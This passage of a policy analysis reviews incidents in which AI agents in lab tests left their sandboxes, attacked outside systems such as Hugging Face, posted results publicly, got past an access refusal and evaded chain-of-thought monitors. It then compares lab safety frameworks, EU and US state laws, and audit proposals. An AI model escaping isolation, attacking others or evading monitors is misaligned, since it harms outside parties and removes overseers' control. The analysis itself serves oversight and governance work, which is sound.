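Detection took from 15 minutes to about three months. The fastest case was the only one in which a lab is known to have had AI monitors watching the model at the time. One case isn't proof, but the monitors plausibly explain the speed, since OpenAI's ordinary security tools had taken days to flag much more aggressive behaviour in July.

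Delays in publication also matter to outsiders. Hugging Face had to defend itself against agents without knowing whose they were. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that a model had posted its benchmark results on GitHub. During that time, OpenAI publicly celebrated the same model's success in mathematics. If OpenAI had published sooner, other labs and evaluators might have checked their own sandboxes before July.

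### What the incidents have in common

In several cases, an agent went around an obstacle: an impossible task at Hugging Face, a missing file in May and a refusal of access at Medicare. None of the agents seems to have set out to attack anyone. OpenAI found that an agent could be more likely to join the message board when its task was harder and when it was allowed more reasoning. Evaluators often allow more reasoning to find out the most a model can do, so a test that measures ability better may also be more likely to go wrong.

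Many of the incidents also happened in tests where the lab had reduced the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after July, OpenAI found that agents attacked systems outside the test less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software from its coding product. Its safeguards for customers would also have flagged the work as dangerous. This suggests that the public product is much safer than the tests were, but the same safeguards would not help in tests of hacking ability, because a lab cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to.

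A monitor can read what the agent does without blocking the task, so a lab can measure a model's full hacking ability and still watch for it leaving the test. The agent might behave differently if it detected the monitor, but that is a small problem compared with an attack on another company. OpenAI now runs its monitors on such tests.

Isolation failed at OpenAI in May, July and September. Each time, the sandbox was supposed to be sealed but still had a connection an agent could use. The failures differed enough that fixing one would not have prevented the next. This supports OpenAI's decision to use several independent barriers, although they are useful only if someone keeps testing each one.

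People often had the information they needed before they acted on it. An OpenAI team saw the message board in late May, 46 days before the break-in, and responders identified it again on 27 June. A faster monitor would have made little difference at either point, because the company had no rule requiring anyone to stop the test. The response to the September escape was somewhat better, because someone looked at the alert almost immediately, but the mechanism for stopping the run failed.

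### How much a few known cases can tell

The known delays probably make detection look faster than it is. Suppose labs discover half of all incidents within two weeks and the other half after a year. By December 2026, people would know about nearly all of the year's quickly discovered incidents and none of the others. The average delay among known cases would be under two weeks, while the true average would be about six months. As labs search more of their old records, they may find 2026 incidents that took much longer to detect than any in the table.

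The frequency of such incidents is also hard to calculate. Anthropic's first three came from a review of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 230,000 and one in 16,000, even if the runs were independent. They probably weren't, since the intrusions began with a misconfigured environment, and other runs in the same environment would have had a higher risk. For most other incidents, the number of comparable runs is not public.

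Comparisons between labs are even less reliable. OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, but it has been searching a very large volume of old records, and that review was still under way in the autumn. A lab that searched less would find fewer incidents even if its models were just as prone to break out.

The incidents also provide little direct evidence about the protection of model weights. In the cases described here, the agents were seeking test results, missing files or public data, and the published accounts do not describe any of them trying to copy a model out of the company. An agent or person trying to steal the weights would have had to get past different defences, which these incidents did not test.

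## What company policies, agreements and laws require

The most detailed rules on testing, security and monitoring at frontier labs are in the labs' own policies. Governments have started to add legal duties, often by requiring labs to publish such policies and follow them.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* binds only OpenAI. Its current thresholds date from April 2025 and concern "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

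OpenAI's framework is firmest on security. A model at the High level requires strict limits on access, multifactor login, staff on call around the clock and regular audits by outside security firms. Monitoring is one of several ways to show that people can't misuse a model. OpenAI can also argue that the model resists misuse or that only trusted users have access to it. The framework is loosest on outside evaluation. If OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing, it will bring in third parties "when available and feasible".

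OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group's advice. The board can reverse leadership's decision. Employees can report violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take proportionate action, but the framework gives no outsider the power to enforce it.

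OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. If that developer is very careless, the standard OpenAI must meet could therefore become much lower.

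The April 2025 text said that OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. That clause became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra might be at that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools and kept many research jobs paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described the safeguards that a Critical model needs. The policy changed what OpenAI did and considerably disrupted its work. But OpenAI was writing the standard at about the time it had to meet it, and it also judged whether it had met it.

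OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Its threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is much lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the older framework does not track as separate categories.

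In OpenAI's framework, the second of three tiers for loss of control includes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring. GPT-6 Astra has already evaded such monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and the framework doesn't say which safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

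On security, the document commits OpenAI to encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and restricted outgoing connections. On outside evaluation, it says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from experts. It covers OpenAI's released models, but internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

### Anthropic's policy and the pause it dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

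Version 3, from February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

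The person who led the rewrite defended it in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. They wrote that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

The strength of the argument depends on how close competitors are. A pause by Anthropic prevents little harm if another lab is about to release an equally dangerous model, but it prevents more if no other lab has the dangerous ability yet. The argument therefore supports an exception for close competition better than it supports dropping the commitment altogether. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are doing the same. It later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but that is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

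The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Its own plan for such models includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests and stronger internal red-teaming. If the Financial Times was right that Anthropic is at or just below SL3, the company could develop these models with security a full level below its own recommendation without breaking its policy.

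Anthropic's plan at the same threshold also calls for at least one disinterested outside expert to review its risk reports. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research plausibly explained much of the increase. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is very close to that doubling. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is far higher. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

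Anthropic mostly checks itself by setting and publishing goals, then grading its own results. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programme's results. A goal this specific is easier to judge than a promise of adequate safety, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

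The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews since April 2026. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, which reduces management's control over who inspects the company, as long as the trust uses its power.

The record of changes in Anthropic (2026) shows what followed when the company fell short of its requirements. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal, disclosed the lapses and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The change may well produce better tests, but it also shows that a company can respond to missing a requirement by loosening it.

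Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 standard for weight security on 14 May 2025 to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic released its first models under ASL-3 that same month. When it admitted in August 2026 that it could not stop sophisticated insiders, it was therefore not admitting a breach of the standard.

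### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also ties safeguards to dangerous abilities, which it calls critical capability levels. The February 2025 version used RAND's scale directly, recommending security around SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. This makes its security recommendations easier to check than OpenAI's list of general practices.

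But DeepMind presented these levels as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Google's internal bodies decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework provides for sharing information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but sets no penalty if Google departs from it.

All three companies thus allow themselves to do less if competitors do less. Each exception is understandable on its own, but together they mean that one lab's weaker safeguards could give the others a reason to weaken theirs.

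### Agreements with the US government

Under a US order of 2 June 2026, companies can voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order covers outside evaluation but not weight security or monitoring. Thirty days is much longer than the three or four days that Apollo and SecureBio had with Astra, and government evaluators may also know about threats that private ones don't. But companies can legally decline, and early access doesn't give the government the power to block a release.

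Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which goes further into how companies run themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. Depending on the terms, an auditor could examine security and monitoring as well as models. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and its standing with the government.

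OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors suggest that a company can claim progress on the accord without what many readers would understand as an audit.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which frontier models exceed. Since August 2025, the duties have applied to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the equipment it runs on.

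The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, not from the Act itself. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they looked early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a company that offers them poor terms may find it easier to use.

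The code's signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders. They should also protect unreleased weights, harden interfaces and have their defences independently checked, but the code doesn't require protection against top state operations. After releasing a model, they should keep monitoring its risks.

If someone steals a model's weights, or a model copies itself out of the company's systems, the company must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days. Few other rules require companies to report stolen weights before the thief has harmed anyone.

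The AI Office enforces the Act and, since August 2026, has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

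OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of how the company follows the code. Its security section uses the code's categories almost word for word. The framework is looser on outside evaluators, saying that OpenAI "may" use them, while the code requires them "unless" an exception applies. The full version that regulators receive could be stricter.

### California, New York and Illinois

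California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe how they use outside evaluators, secure unreleased weights, and manage risks from models they use internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that describes, among other things, how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it.

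SB 53 requires a company to describe its use of outside evaluators but does not set a minimum amount of outside evaluation. It also does not require live monitoring or a particular level of security. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

Making a company's own words enforceable is a clever way to regulate a field where officials don't yet know what to require, but it gives companies good reason to put their more ambitious promises in documents they can't be fined for breaking. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices under the *Preparedness Framework* go beyond the law, and Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes a list in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic's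 compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so it could qualify only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring. That clause requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers agents that tried to fool a scorer and left their reasoning in plain view.

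SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so a lab employee who tells an evaluator about a danger would need some other legal protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53, with the same emphasis on disclosure. It gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident, creates a state office to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

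Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether a lab followed its framework. The other two states leave that check mostly to the company, its employees and any official who investigates.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with who would audit AI. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been optional, but a certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. Neither approach would do much good without clear standards for the auditors to apply.

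### What is binding

| Instrument | Force | What it covers | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding now | Testing, security, incident reports | AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; a way to comply with the Act | Outside evaluation, security, monitoring after release | AI Office | Action under the Act |
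| California SB 53 | Binding now | Published framework, security practices, incident reports | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports | State authorities | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual audits | Auditors | – |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access before release | US government | No penalty for declining |
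| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Auditor and board | Not legally enforceable |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies | Voluntary, except where a law enforces them | All three safeguards, to differing degrees | Mainly the company | The company decides |

### Federal proposals

A federal law could replace this patchwork or add to it. The FRONTIER Act is one proposal, and a leaked Anthropic draft is another. thezvi described the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin objected that the draft also seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

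In November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposed five elements as a minimum for any law and opposed broad federal limits on what states can do. That position is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft.

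BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants common international standards for evidence and safeguards, with roles for CAISI, state laws and a federal framework. The company argues that shared standards would prevent conflicting national rules and help countries that lack technical expertise.

### Voluntary schemes or mandatory audits

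The main arguments for voluntary schemes are that companies can act faster than legislatures and that methods for testing and monitoring models are still changing. OpenAI required live monitoring for many of its training runs within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. A legislature would have taken far longer, and might have required chain-of-thought monitoring just as models were getting better at evading it. Evaluators are still working out how to score a model that cheats, and a law that required today's tests could make companies spend money on them after they had stopped being very informative.

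Companies may also share more when they can control the terms. METR learned a great deal about four labs' internal models by promising the labs that they could withdraw quietly. A lab facing an inspector with legal powers might send every question to its lawyers and answer only what the law requires. Mandatory audits would also need far more qualified people than the small teams now doing this work. If the law required audits before enough of those people were available, firms that know little about AI might carry them out using checklists.

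Those are good arguments against a badly designed audit, but the main weakness of voluntary schemes is still that a company can change its mind. Anthropic openly explained why it dropped its pause commitment, and its reasons may be sound, but nobody outside the company had to agree. A lab can also withdraw evaluators' access without outside agreement.

Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause is also an argument for regulation. If being careful alone puts a lab at a disadvantage, a rule that also binds its competitors removes much of that disadvantage. The company accepts this, and writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. A national law would still not bind foreign competitors, which is why both Anthropic and OpenAI want countries to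 align their standards.

Mandatory audits would be most useful for checking simple facts that a company may not know about itself. An auditor who listed every route to Anthropic's models and checked that the biological-weapons filters ran on each would have had a good chance of finding the gap on its contractor platforms. That kind of check doesn't require settled science, but auditors would be less help in deciding whether a model is secretly misaligned, because nobody yet has a reliable test for that.

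An audit also needs consequences. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and regulators have a 50% chance of discovering its absence. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty for one violation is $500,000, so a company that cared only about fines would skip the safeguard. Under the EU's limit of 3% of turnover, a company with $20 billion in turnover would face a fine of up to $600 million, or an expected penalty of $300 million, and would install it. Labs care about more than fines, but the first calculation suggests that current state penalties will work mainly through publicity.

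The two approaches can be combined. A law could require every large lab to have an auditor it does not choose, to give that auditor access to records and staff, and to act on serious findings. The technical standards could stay outside the statute so that an expert body could revise them as models change. Companies could still promise more than the law requires. The hardest part would be making the expert body independent enough of the labs, since most people who know how frontier models work are employed by the labs or depend on them for access.
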